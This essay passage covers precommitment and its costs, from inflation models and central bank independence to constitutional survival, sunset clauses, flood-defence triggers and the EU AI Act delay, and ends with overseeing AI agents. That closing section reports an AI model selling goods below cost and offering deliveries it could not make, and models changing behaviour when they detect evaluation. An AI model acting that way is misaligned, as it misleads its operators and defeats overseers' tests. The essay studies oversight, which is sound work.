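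A new version of either document doesn't by itself change the models already in use. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the preferences developers collect for training reflect the time of collection and don't update afterwards. A company therefore has to retrain or replace the model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, states that OpenAI's models did not yet fully reflect the October revision and that the company was exploring new training methods. Replacing a model also doesn't change the advice it has already given. If a city recorded which model, and which version of the model's document, was used for each recommendation, it could ask the new model the same question and reconsider any project it had not yet started.

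## When does it help to bind future decisions?

A city that can reconsider its projects whenever public opinion changes is less likely to keep acting on old values, but its promises are harder to believe. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain. Suppose a government wants nobody to build there, because the benefits of living there don't justify the cost of flood defences. It announces that it will never pay for levees. But once houses are standing, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People can see this in advance, so they build anyway, and the government then pays for the levees.

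Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that is best today is not the one a later decision-maker will want to carry out, even if nobody's values have changed. The government's promise was useful because it could influence where people built. After they have built, keeping the promise brings no further benefit, so a government that considers only future consequences will break it.

Kydland and Prescott stress that officials who act this way need not be "stupid or evil", or even short-sighted. They were criticizing the use of optimal control theory, mathematical methods for choosing the best action at each step given the current situation. Planning software that recalculated its advice every year could make the same mistake, even if it had exactly the same goals as the city, unless its designers had modelled how people respond to the advice they expect.

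One remedy is precommitment, which means limiting one's own later choices. A law against building on the flood plain would do this if the government could not easily repeal it.

### Why would an official break a promise of stable prices?

The best-known example concerns inflation. In a version adapted from Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, an official tries to minimise

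loss = ½π² − λ(π − e).

Here π is inflation in per cent, e is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages and loans, and λ is the gain from each point of surprise inflation. Surprise inflation makes labour cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people. It also reduces the real value of the government's debt. In 1981 the US public debt was about $1 trillion, so each point of surprise inflation cut its real value by about $10 billion.

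People form their expectations before the official acts. A little more inflation increases the first term of the loss at a rate of π and reduces the loss through the second at a rate of λ, so the official raises inflation until π = λ. But people can work this out, so they expect inflation of λ. Inflation then surprises no one, and the loss is ½λ². If the official had to keep a promise of zero inflation and everyone believed it, the loss would be zero.

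With λ = 4, there are four possible results. A negative loss is a gain.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding promise of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free choice, which people foresee | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Promise of zero that people believe and the official breaks | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| Promise of zero that people doubt and the official keeps | 4 | 0 | 16 |

An official who promises low inflation gains by breaking the promise if people believe it. Keeping the promise when people doubt it leaves the official worst off, because wages have already risen to match the inflation people expected, and firms cut jobs. Good intentions are therefore not enough, and the official needs a way to make the promise believable.

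Barro and Gordon asked whether concern for reputation could do this. Suppose people who have been deceived expect 4 per cent inflation the next year and then trust the official again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation brings a gain of 8 now and a loss of 8 a year later. An official who gives next year's losses 90 per cent of the weight of this year's would still break that promise, but would keep a promise of about 0.2 per cent. One who gives them half the weight would keep no promise below about 1.3 per cent. Reputation therefore works better for officials who expect to be in office long enough to suffer the consequences, which is one argument for giving central bank governors long terms.

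### What does a fixed rule cost?

An official who must follow a fixed rule can't respond to events that its drafters did not foresee. In his 1986 conference paper *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff points out that economists by then understood how to handle an oil shock much better than they had in 1960. A law written in 1960 would have held officials to the earlier understanding. Drafters could add a vague exception for emergencies, but officials might abuse it.

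Suppose λ is 4 in nine years out of ten, and an emergency such as a war raises it to 20 in the tenth. People form their expectations before they know which kind of year it will be.

| Arrangement | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in an emergency | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 4 | 20 | 4.2 |
| Fixed rule of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Official who gives inflation double weight | 2 | 10 | −4.7 |
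| Rule of zero with an escape clause | 0 | 20 | −8.8 |

The numbers are invented, and the fixed rule would do best if emergencies never happened. But the example shows why economists looked for compromises between a fixed rule and free choice.

One compromise is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Rogoff (1985) showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that such a "conservative" central banker can leave society better off by its own standards, because people expect lower inflation. The extra weight on inflation should be large but not unlimited. In the example, an official who gave inflation ten times the normal weight would allow only 2 per cent inflation in an emergency, and the average gain would fall from 4.7 to 2.0.

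An escape clause lets officials suspend a rule in exceptional circumstances. In *Monetary Policy Strategies*, Flood and Isard (1988) proposed that central bankers follow a simple, precise rule in normal times and face a penalty if they override it. For example, if overriding the rule gains an official 8 in an ordinary year and 200 in an emergency, any penalty between those figures would deter overrides in ordinary years but still allow them in emergencies. Flood and Isard mention lower bonuses and endless testimony to Congress as possible penalties, and admit that a country might have to experiment to find the right severity.

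The two compromises can also work together. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Susanne Lohmann describes a government that appoints a conservative central banker but can dismiss that person if it accepts some loss. The banker resists ordinary pressure but gives way in an extreme shock, because the government would then be willing to accept the loss and dismiss the banker.

An escape clause is harder to use well if only the central bank can tell whether an emergency is real. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) recommends a legal cap on inflation for this situation. Central bankers could use their private knowledge freely below the cap, which would be tighter where they were more tempted to cause surprise inflation.

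Britain has an escape clause in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998) of the Bank of England Act, which lets the Treasury issue an order directing the Bank on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The order lapses after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. Even with approval, it ends after three months. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025) report in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* that the Treasury had never used this power, even during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. The Bank had enough freedom to respond to both on its own, for example by buying bonds on a huge scale. We therefore don't know how well the clause would work if the Treasury and the Bank disagreed in a crisis.

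### Did independent central banks lower inflation?

Many governments have bound themselves by giving control of interest rates to an independent central bank. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) credits research on time inconsistency with influencing reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and Britain.

The early evidence looked striking. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent ones. Countries with independent banks did not have noticeably slower growth or higher unemployment. This is what the simple model predicts, since expected inflation brings no extra jobs.

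But countries that dislike inflation may also be more likely to choose independent central banks. Many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and might have voted against inflationary governments whoever set interest rates. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that low inflation depended on political support, especially from the financial industry, and that this support also explained why some central banks were independent. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) argues that governments make strong commitments to fixed exchange rates only when they have a good chance of keeping them, because breaking such a commitment is damaging. Some of the good results of commitments may therefore come from the conditions that made them possible.

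Later studies address this objection by following countries as their laws change, although inflation fell in much of the world during the 1990s, whether or not countries reformed. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2008 that reforms lowered inflation mainly in countries where politicians faced moderate legal and political limits. Governments could ignore the new law if those limits were weak, while strong limits left less for a reform to correct. In 2020 Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez examined 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave central banks more independence. The association was stronger in more democratic countries.

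Thomas Drechsel used records of meetings between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials to study political pressure on the Fed. His method relies on Richard Nixon's efforts to get lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Drechsel estimates that such pressure raised prices for years without increasing output. His evidence captures the temptation in the model more directly than a comparison of countries does, but it depends heavily on one president. Together, the studies make it likely that central bank independence lowers inflation where governments obey the law, although the effect is probably smaller than the 1993 comparison suggested.

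It is less clear that independence works the way the model describes. If people believed an independent bank's promises, the bank should be able to bring inflation down with little unemployment. But Germany had two serious recessions between 1980 and the mid-1990s while its highly trusted central bank kept inflation low. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, doubted that central bankers felt the temptation at all, because they could decide not to push unemployment below its sustainable level. In the model, λ would then be zero, so free choice would already give stable prices and a binding rule would have only drawbacks.

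### Why is one interest-rate decision so hard to judge?

A change in interest rates affects borrowing first, then spending and jobs, and finally wages and prices. Central banks usually expect the largest effect on inflation after 18 to 24 months. A committee that meets eight times a year will therefore make another 12 to 16 decisions before it sees most of the effect of the first.

By then, other events have changed prices as well. The Bank of England cut its main rate to 0.1 per cent in March 2020 and kept it there until December 2021. British inflation peaked at 11.1 per cent in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had sharply raised energy prices. Higher rates in 2021 would probably have reduced the peak somewhat, but nobody can rerun those two years to find out by how much, or how many people they would have put out of work.

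This delay makes the temptation stronger. A government that controls interest rates can cut them a year before an election and enjoy the extra growth, while most of the inflation arrives after the vote. The delay also makes it hard to hold central bankers to account. Inflation in a new governor's first year mostly reflects the previous governor's decisions, so a government that dismissed governors over the latest figures would often punish the wrong person.

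From the mid-1970s, several large countries used growth in the money supply as an early guide to inflation. Flood and Isard explain that central banks found inflation hard to forecast and believed that the money supply was reliably linked to it. New financial products and looser regulation then changed that link. The British economist Charles Goodhart had warned in 1975 that such statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. A government that had written a money target into its constitution would have been bound to keep pursuing it after the link changed.

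Most central banks now have a public inflation target and explain their forecasts. Outsiders can check a forecast's reasoning straight away, though they must wait two years for the result. In Britain, the chancellor also restates the target in a letter at least once a year. Ministers can therefore change the target openly, but they can't order a rate cut next month. Other countries have changed their central bank's goals by law. According to Salib and Ghazaleh, New Zealand gave employment equal status with price stability in 2019, and a new government returned to price stability alone in 2023.

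### Who holds the rope?

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the classic account of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be let go.

For Elster, people bind themselves when they change something in the outside world now to make a particular later choice more likely. A private resolution doesn't count, since the person can drop it. Binding must also be easier than resisting the temptation would be later. Ulysses could calmly give his orders before the ship came within earshot of the song, which he could not have resisted by willpower.

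In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster argues that the people who write a constitution mostly bind others, such as their political rivals and later generations, and often do so to protect their own interests. He had earlier thought that a society uses a constitution as Ulysses used his ropes, to protect itself against its own future passions. Ulysses's crew had wax in their ears and could not hear the Sirens, but the judges and officials who enforce a constitution belong to the society it binds and may share its passions.

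Binding future decisions is harder to justify when the people it burdens may never have agreed to it. Ulysses, by contrast, chose to be tied to the mast and was the one who suffered for it, and his crew untied him once the danger had passed.

Some political commitments are closer to what Ulysses did. Britain's Labour government announced within days of winning the 1997 election that it would give the Bank of England control of interest rates. It gave up a power it would otherwise have had for its whole term, binding itself as well as its successors. If it had waited until it was about to lose office, the same law would have looked more like an attempt to bind its rivals.

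### When can courts change a dead donor's instructions?

A charitable trust binds trustees to use a donor's money for a stated purpose and to follow the donor's instructions, even long after the donor has died. English law allows such a trust to last forever, whereas most private trusts must eventually end.

When the purpose of a charitable gift becomes impossible or useless, a court can redirect the money to a similar purpose under a doctrine called cy-près ("as near as possible"). The Boston abolitionist Francis Jackson, who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help people who had escaped from it. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, and Jackson's relatives argued that the gifts had failed. In 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts instead directed the money towards educating freed people in the South and helping poor Black people in Boston. Abolition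 had fulfilled the original purpose, but the court could still tell what Jackson cared about.

Courts are more reluctant to change the purpose of a charitable gift when that purpose is merely a poor use of money. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares then worth about $10 million to help people in Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. A takeover raised their value to more than $250 million. The foundation that managed the money asked a court to let it spend some in poorer parts of the San Francisco area, where it could do more good. In 1986 the judge refused, because the original purpose was still possible.

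That decision protected Buck's wishes and reassured other donors that trustees could not redirect their gifts whenever they found a better use for them. But it kept a large sum in a place with relatively little need. English law is now more flexible. Since 1960 courts have been able to change a purpose that no longer provides a suitable and effective use of the money, and since 2006 they have had to consider current social and economic conditions as well as the spirit of the gift.

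### When has binding been worth the cost?

Binding future decisions worked best against a temptation that people could describe in advance. Ulysses knew what the Sirens' song would do, and governments had seen politicians cut interest rates before elections. A vague fear that later officials might make poor decisions is a much weaker reason to bind them, because a rule without a specific target is as likely to block a good decision as a bad one.

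The goal also had to stay the same. People who want stable prices this year usually want them next year too, and a voter who enjoys a pre-election boom may well regret the inflation that follows. By contrast, Americans who came to support same-sex marriage after 1996 had changed their values rather than given in to a temptation they would later regret. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether people would later be glad of the restriction, though they have to guess when they write the rule.

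Even a good rule needs a lawful way out that is difficult enough to discourage casual use. Parliament's 28-day limit and the courts' control over charitable trusts both provide one. Without such an exit, people faced with a disastrous rule must choose between obeying it and breaking the law, and permanent enforcement by AI could make breaking it impossible. Escape clauses deal with emergencies, but rules also need regular ways to be amended or expire as circumstances gradually change.

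A city with an AI flood planner could apply these conditions to each of the planner's settings. It has good reason to bind itself not to approve houses on the flood plain, because developers will press for them and later residents will pay for the defences. It could require a public vote and a two-year delay before anyone changed that setting, with a short exception for emergencies. It has much less reason to protect the value the planner places on an hour of a commuter's time. The city faces no obvious temptation to distort that figure, and residents may come to see it differently, so the city should leave it easy to change.

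## How do institutions revise rules that were meant to last?

Six months after the US Constitution took effect, Thomas Jefferson argued in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789) that no constitution or law could rightly last more than 19 years. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but can't bind the next.

Jefferson calculated the 19 years from a French table of ages at death. In a stable population that matched the table, half the adults alive on any day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later. From then on, most adults would be people who had been too young to have a say in the law. People live longer now, so the same method would give roughly 30 years in a rich country.

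Jefferson expected the objection that a new generation could simply repeal any law it disliked. He replied that majorities often fail to get their way, because representation is unequal, factions take over assemblies and bribery corrupts them. With an expiry date, the people who want to keep a law have to win the vote, rather than the people who want to repeal it.

In his February 1790 reply to Jefferson, reprinted in Teaching American History's *The Madison-Jefferson Exchange on the Ratification and the Bill of Rights*, Madison warned that a government in need of regular renewal would lose the respect that comes with age and give factions a fixed date to fight over. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so property would lose value as the renewal date approached. Some debts also benefit people not yet born, such as money borrowed to repel an invasion. By the same reasoning, residents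 who inherit a sound flood wall can fairly inherit part of the loan that paid for it.

Madison's alternative was tacit assent, the idea that people accept an existing law if they don't object to it. Otherwise, he argued, everyone who came of age would have to agree to every law, including the rule that the majority decides. But people may also stay silent because they can't organise, which was Jefferson's objection to relying on repeal. The two men disagreed mainly about what should happen when nobody acts. Designers of AI agents face the same question when a request for approval goes unanswered.

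Conner (2025), in *Jefferson and Madison Letters*, observes that Madison got his wish for a long-lived Constitution. Most other countries have come closer to Jefferson's timetable.

### How long do constitutions last?

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced 792 national constitutions from 1789 to 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and the other 192 were still in force.

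One study counted a constitution as dead when a country suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. This definition usually separates large changes from small ones. Across 92 features, amended constitutions had a correlation of 0.98 with their earlier versions, while new constitutions had a correlation of only 0.53 with the ones they replaced. But South Korea, for example, has overhauled its constitution several times by amendment, so a constitution can count as surviving even after most of its contents have changed.

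The 192 living constitutions created a problem for the averages. One adopted in 2000 was six years old when the data ended, and nobody knew how long it would last. Both leaving it out and recording its lifespan as six years would make constitutions look shorter-lived than they are. Elkins and colleagues used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The share of constitutions that survive to a given age is

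(1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) × …

with one term for each year of age. Here n is the number of constitutions known to have reached that year and d is the number that ended during it. The constitution from 2000 counts towards n for six years and then drops out of the calculation.

Constitutions lasted 17 years on average. Half had ended by age 18, about 7 per cent ended before age two, and 19 per cent lasted to age 50. The average was 32 years in Western Europe and about 12 in Latin America.

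A second model estimated how events and design affected the risk that a constitution would end in a given year. A recent coup roughly doubled that risk, and defeat in war raised it by half. Where a court could review laws, the risk was about 43 per cent lower.

Friedman, in *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, summarises the theory that the three researchers later developed in a book. They treat a constitution as a bargain, which lasts as long as the groups that matter would rather keep or adjust it than start again. Three features of its design help:

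- **Inclusion** is how widely people take part in writing, approving and maintaining the constitution. In the 2007 study, constitutions that the public had ratified lasted longer in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum is poor evidence of consent.
- **Flexibility** is how easily people can change the constitution, by amendment or through the courts. A constitution that was easy to amend had an estimated 70 per cent chance of reaching 50, compared with 13 per cent for one that was hard to amend.
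- **Specificity** is how much detail the constitution contains and how many subjects it covers.

Elkins and colleagues predicted that long, detailed constitutions would not last as long as others, because they leave leaders less room to adapt, but they lasted slightly longer. The researchers have since suggested that written details show the parties trusted each other enough to settle them, and give interest groups something to defend. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested on other data.

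### Why do the published lifespans differ?

What looks like the same research has produced average lifespans for constitutions of 15, 16, 17 and 19 years. The earliest figure comes from a 2006 draft by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, also called *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*. The next comes from the University of Illinois News Bureau, which reported on the project while it was under way. The last comes from their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*.

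| Figure | Measure | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 14.9 years | Mean lifespan | 736 constitutions, 1789–2005 (2006 draft) |
| 8 years | Median lifespan | The same |
| 16 years | Average lifespan | About 760 constitutions (news report) |
| 17 years | Mean lifespan | 792 constitutions, 1789–2006 (2007 paper) |
| 18 years | Age by which half have ended | The same |
| 19 years | Predicted life expectancy | 2009 book |

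The number of constitutions grew as the researchers filled gaps and began counting reinstated ones. This may explain the small rise in the mean, but it can't explain the halfway point's rise from 8 years to 18. That probably happened because survival analysis accounts for constitutions still in force, while a plain median treats them as finished or ignores them.

According to the publisher's description of the book, only half of constitutions last more than nine years, but the University of Illinois's Cline Center carries the same description with "nineteen" in place of "nine". Nineteen fits the book's prediction and the 2007 survival curve. Nine is close to the plain median in the 2006 draft, so it could be a misprint or a different measure.

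In a blog post on the book's findings, *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins put a constitution's highest yearly risk of death at 27 in 1,000, at age fifteen. If the risk never rose above that, about 60 per cent of constitutions would still be in force after 19 years, so this risk curve and the halfway point of 18 or 19 years can't both describe the full set of constitutions.

Constitutional lifespans also vary widely by region, which a worldwide average hides. In *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, Brian Christopher Jones (2025) calculated average observed lifespans of 43 years in Western Europe and North America and 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The first figure includes Britain's unwritten constitution, which he counted as 336 years old and the 2007 study left out. Without Britain, that average would be about 40.

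### How did the two oldest constitutions survive?

Norway adopted its constitution in 1814, and only the American one is older. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014), a paper Norway's foreign ministry funded for the bicentenary, attributes the constitution's survival mainly to its flexibility. A member of parliament proposes an amendment, and voters then elect a new parliament, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority. The process is slow enough for voters to react, but it gives no other body a veto.

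Norwegians had used this procedure to make 316 amendments to their constitution, in 67 different years. At first only property owners and civil servants could vote. Amendments extended the vote to taxpayers in 1884, all men over 25 in 1898, women who paid tax in 1907 and all women over 25 in 1913. Other amendments let Jews into the country in 1851 and Jesuits in 1956. Norway's amended text is more like constitutions written since 1990 than like the American, Dutch and Belgian constitutions, which are about as old as Norway's.

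Luck and individual decisions mattered too. In 1940 the German occupiers demanded that King Haakon VII recognise a government led by Vidkun Quisling, and he refused. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that if he had agreed, Norwegians might have wanted a new constitution after the war.

The US Constitution has lasted even though it is hard to amend. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and only 27 have passed. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, compare the Constitution to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who smoked for most of her life and died at 122. The American case is no more evidence that rigid constitutions last than hers is that smoking is safe. Ginsburg and Melton think the Constitution has survived because courts kept reinterpreting it, which courts in most countries are unable or unwilling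 to do.

### Did flexibility make constitutions last, and is that good?

Constitutions are not randomly assigned to countries. A country whose politicians usually compromise may both choose an easy amendment procedure and be less likely to discard its constitution. Elkins and colleagues adjusted for wealth, ethnic divisions, democracy, wars and coups, but they could not measure everything that makes politics stable.

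In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton report that a country's amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than its "amendment culture", measured by how often it amended its previous constitution. A country that copied Norway's rule might therefore not amend its constitution as often as Norway does. According to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, America's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended.

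A constitution can also survive because leaders are able to amend the limits it places on them. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia secured amendments that let them run for re-election. The study counts these constitutions as survivors because the presidents followed the amendment procedure. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez could not get the amendments he wanted, so he replaced the constitution with one that lengthened the presidential term. An easier amendment procedure might have preserved the old constitution without preserving its limit on his power.

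The evidence that it is good for constitutions to last is mostly correlational. Countries whose constitutions had lasted more than 17 years received an average of $1.54 billion a year in foreign investment, compared with $0.38 billion for the others. But investors prefer rich, peaceful countries, which also tend to keep their constitutions. Long-lived constitutions are also more common in stable democracies, but that correlation has the same problem. Replacing constitutions periodically also has some benefits, according to the book's *Conclusion*.

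How long a rule lasts is a poor measure of how well it reflects the values of the people it governs. Chile's 1980 constitution, written under the dictator Augusto Pinochet, was substantially amended and remained in force after he left power. We can't infer from its age alone whether Chileans had come to endorse it or were unable to replace it.

### Do expiry dates make people reconsider?

Jefferson's idea survives in the sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. A scheduled review is weaker because the rule stays in force if the reviewers do nothing.

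Legislators often renew expiring laws with little change. Within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974, Britain's Parliament passed an anti-terrorism law that was set to expire after six months. It kept versions of that law in force for more than 25 years, then replaced them with a permanent one. The Coronavirus Act of 2020 required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. In the first vote, after a 90-minute debate, members kept them by 330 to 24. Members could only accept or reject the powers as a package. Most of the powers expired after two years, as planned.

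Even a thorough review can leave an important part of a law unchanged. From 1965, the US Voting Rights Act required places with a history of racial discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. When Congress renewed this requirement in 2006, it held many hearings and collected thousands of pages of evidence on whether the requirement was still needed. But it avoided the harder argument about where the requirement should apply, and kept a formula based on election data from 1964 to 1972. The Supreme Court struck down the formula in 2013 because it was out of date.

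The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had a more mixed result. Congress set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended one of the other two, which intelligence officials secretly used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly and then ended bulk collection. The deadline helped critics force a change, but only because the programme had been leaked.

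Sometimes a law expires even though most people want to keep it. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004, ten years after it began. Polls that year found majority support for keeping it. The Senate narrowly voted to add an extension to another bill, but that bill failed, and the House never voted on an extension. The obstacles that Jefferson said stop majorities from repealing bad laws can also stop them from renewing laws they like.

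An expiry date also has little effect if people can carry on without renewal. Congress sets end dates on the laws that authorise many federal programmes, but it can keep funding a programme after its authorisation expires. The Congressional Budget Office counted about $516 billion of such spending in 2024, including money for veterans' health care, whose authorisation ran out in 1998.

These cases were not chosen at random, so we can't use them to estimate what share of expiring laws legislators truly reconsider. But they suggest that legislators are more likely to reconsider a law when somebody has the job of preparing the review. In Texas, a commission with its own staff reviews most state agencies about every 12 years, and an agency closes unless the legislature renews it. Since 1977 the state has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more. It has kept most of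 the others, often with changes the commission recommended.

Scheduled reviews of whole constitutions have produced less. New Hampshire's 1784 constitution provided for a convention after seven years. That convention made substantial changes in 1791, but Friedman reports that voters then turned down further conventions for many decades. Fourteen US states now ask voters about every 10 or 20 years whether to hold a convention, and from 1985 to 2025 none of them called one as a result. Voters may have been content with their constitutions, or may have feared what a convention would do to the parts they liked, but a yes-or-no question about the whole document doesn't show which.

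### How can a plan change before it is too late?

An adaptive plan requires people to change course when a measurement reaches a value agreed in advance, called a trigger point. A calendar date is a poor guide to when to change course when nobody knows how quickly conditions will change.

The Environment Agency updates the whole of Thames Estuary 2100, its plan for protecting London and the estuary from flooding, about every ten years. It also monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and public attitudes to flood risk, and reviews them every five years. The 2023 update moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. In the Netherlands, the Delta Programme reports every year and reconsiders its main strategies every six years.

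A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work. Suppose a city needs a new barrier once the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and will take 15 years to decide on it and build it. The trigger is then

trigger = 50 cm − (yearly rise × 15 years).

| | Sea rises 5 mm a year | Sea rises 10 mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rise during the 15 years | 7.5 cm | 15 cm |
| Trigger | 42.5 cm | 35 cm |
| Time until the trigger, starting from zero | 85 years | 35 years |
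| Trigger if a dispute adds five years | 40 cm | 30 cm |

The sea could start rising faster after the city has set its trigger. If the city waits to act until the sea has risen 42.5 centimetres, and the sea is by then rising 10 millimetres a year, the rise reaches 50 centimetres in seven and a half years. The barrier is still seven and a half years from completion, and the sea will have risen 57.5 centimetres by the time it opens. If the city acts at 35 centimetres but the sea rises at only 5 millimetres a year, the barrier opens 15 years early. Building early wastes money and commits the city to a design it might have improved, but it keeps the city dry.

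Measurement adds to the delay. The average sea level at one place can change by several centimetres from one year to the next, so a single high reading could set off the trigger too soon. A ten-year average is steadier but lags the current level by about five years, so the city would have to lower the trigger by as much as it would to allow for a five-year dispute.

The city can reduce the cost of a mistake by splitting the decision. At 35 centimetres it could reserve the land, choose a design and obtain permission, all of which cost far less than a barrier. If this took five of the 15 years, construction would need only ten, so even at the faster rate the city could wait until 40 centimetres to start building.

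The 50-centimetre limit depends on engineering and on values, including how much flooding residents will accept and how much they will pay to avoid it. A later generation might prefer to move some homes away from the water. The Environment Agency's decision to monitor public attitudes is therefore useful, although survey results are harder to turn into a trigger than tide-gauge readings. Someone must also have the authority and money to act when the trigger is reached. Otherwise, officials who find the barrier too expensive can argue for a higher limit.

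### Why did the EU delay its rules for high-risk AI?

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, with different parts taking effect over several years. It requires companies to manage the risks of high-risk AI systems, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

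An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the deadlines for the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. It also added a ban, which began in December 2026, on AI apps that create fake nude images of people. Lawmakers tightened one part of the Act and delayed another before seeing how the high-risk duties worked in practice.

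The best argument for the delay is that companies did not yet know how to comply. The Act states its duties in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards, which Europe's standards bodies were well behind schedule in writing. Some countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. If the duties had begun on time, cautious companies might have spent heavily on measures that the standards later made unnecessary, while others ignored duties that nobody was ready to enforce. Small companies, which can't afford many lawyers, would have had the most trouble.

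One argument against the delay is that someone rejected by a hiring program in 2027 will have fewer safeguards than the original Act would have provided, though data protection and discrimination law will still apply. The original Act also largely exempted high-risk systems in use before the duties began, unless their makers changed them significantly. If that cut-off moves with the start date, companies have 16 more months to put the first group of systems into use under the exemption, and some of those systems may run for years.

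The delay also makes later deadlines harder to believe. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that waited lost nothing. Kydland and Prescott used the flood plain to illustrate this problem. Once enough companies are unprepared, postponing looks better than enforcing, and companies that expect this have less reason to prepare.

The delay was easier to justify than a repeal would have been, because it kept the duties and gave the people writing the standards time to finish. But fixed dates don't ensure that the standards will be ready. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed that the duties begin a set time after it confirmed that the standards and other support were available, and by the new dates at the latest. That would have allowed an earlier start if the standards were finished quickly, but it would have made planning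 harder for companies and given the Commission more control over the timing. Lawmakers chose the certainty of fixed dates. If the standards are still unfinished in late 2027, companies will have good reason to expect another delay.

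## How should an AI system's pace and its oversight be matched?

Exchanges, central banks and parliaments developed circuit breakers, escape clauses and expiry dates to restrain traders and officials. Some of these methods work less well on AI agents, but overseers can also run checks on AI that nobody could run on a person.

### What carries over to AI agents?

An exchange can act on a single price, but no single measure covers all of an AI agent's mistakes. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them, and offered to deliver products in person, which it could not do. A limit on losses could have stopped the below-cost sales, but not the delivery offer. An organisation therefore needs separate limits for spending, messages,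 file changes and so on, and each limit covers only the mistakes its designers thought to measure.

An exchange also has authority over everyone who trades on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes between agents that belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. A company can halt its own agents immediately. It can halt a supplier's agents only if the supplier has agreed, and on the open internet it can do little more than disconnect.

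Companies can copy agents, so one flaw can appear in thousands of places. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. People tend to make different mistakes, so a colleague often catches what someone else missed, but a second copy of the same model may well miss the same things as the first.

An official such as a central bank governor has a reputation to protect and eventually leaves, and successors bring newer values to the job. A model has no career, and it keeps what it learned in training until somebody retrains or replaces it. Organisations that use a model for long-term decisions need a substitute for retirement, such as a date by which they must decide again which model to use.

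A company can log everything an agent does, pause it halfway through a task and retrain it. An engineer can give the same request to 1,000 copies, change one detail and count how many decide differently, which nobody can do with a committee. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, so good answers in a test may not predict good conduct afterwards. Retraining also changes every copy, so a faulty correction affects them all.

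### Pausing before the choices that matter

In November 2026, Reichel and colleagues proposed "deliberate pacing" for coding agents. The agent pauses before a consequential choice, or holds back the work that depends on it, until a developer has looked at the choice. Routine work continues without interruption.

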